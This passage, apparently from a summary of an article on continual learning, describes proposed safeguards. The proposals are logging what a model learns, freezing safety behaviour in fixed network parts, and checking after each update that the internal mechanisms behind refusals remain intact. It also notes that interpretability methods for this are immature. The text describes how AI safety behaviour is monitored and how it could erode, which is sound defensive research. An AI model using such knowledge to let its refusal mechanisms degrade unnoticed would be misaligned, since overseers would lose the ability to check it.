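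Other proposals are to log what the model learns, to keep safety behaviour in a part of the network that can't change during deployment, and to check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. This check could run more often than a full evaluation and might detect damage before it affects behaviour. It would depend on interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, and the article acknowledges that researchers have no mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns.

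The article also judges that frontier models were still some way from continual learning at scale in January 2026. A provider that freezes each version can therefore still evaluate the model its users will get. During training, however, the model uses tools while its weights change with every update, so the problem already exists there.
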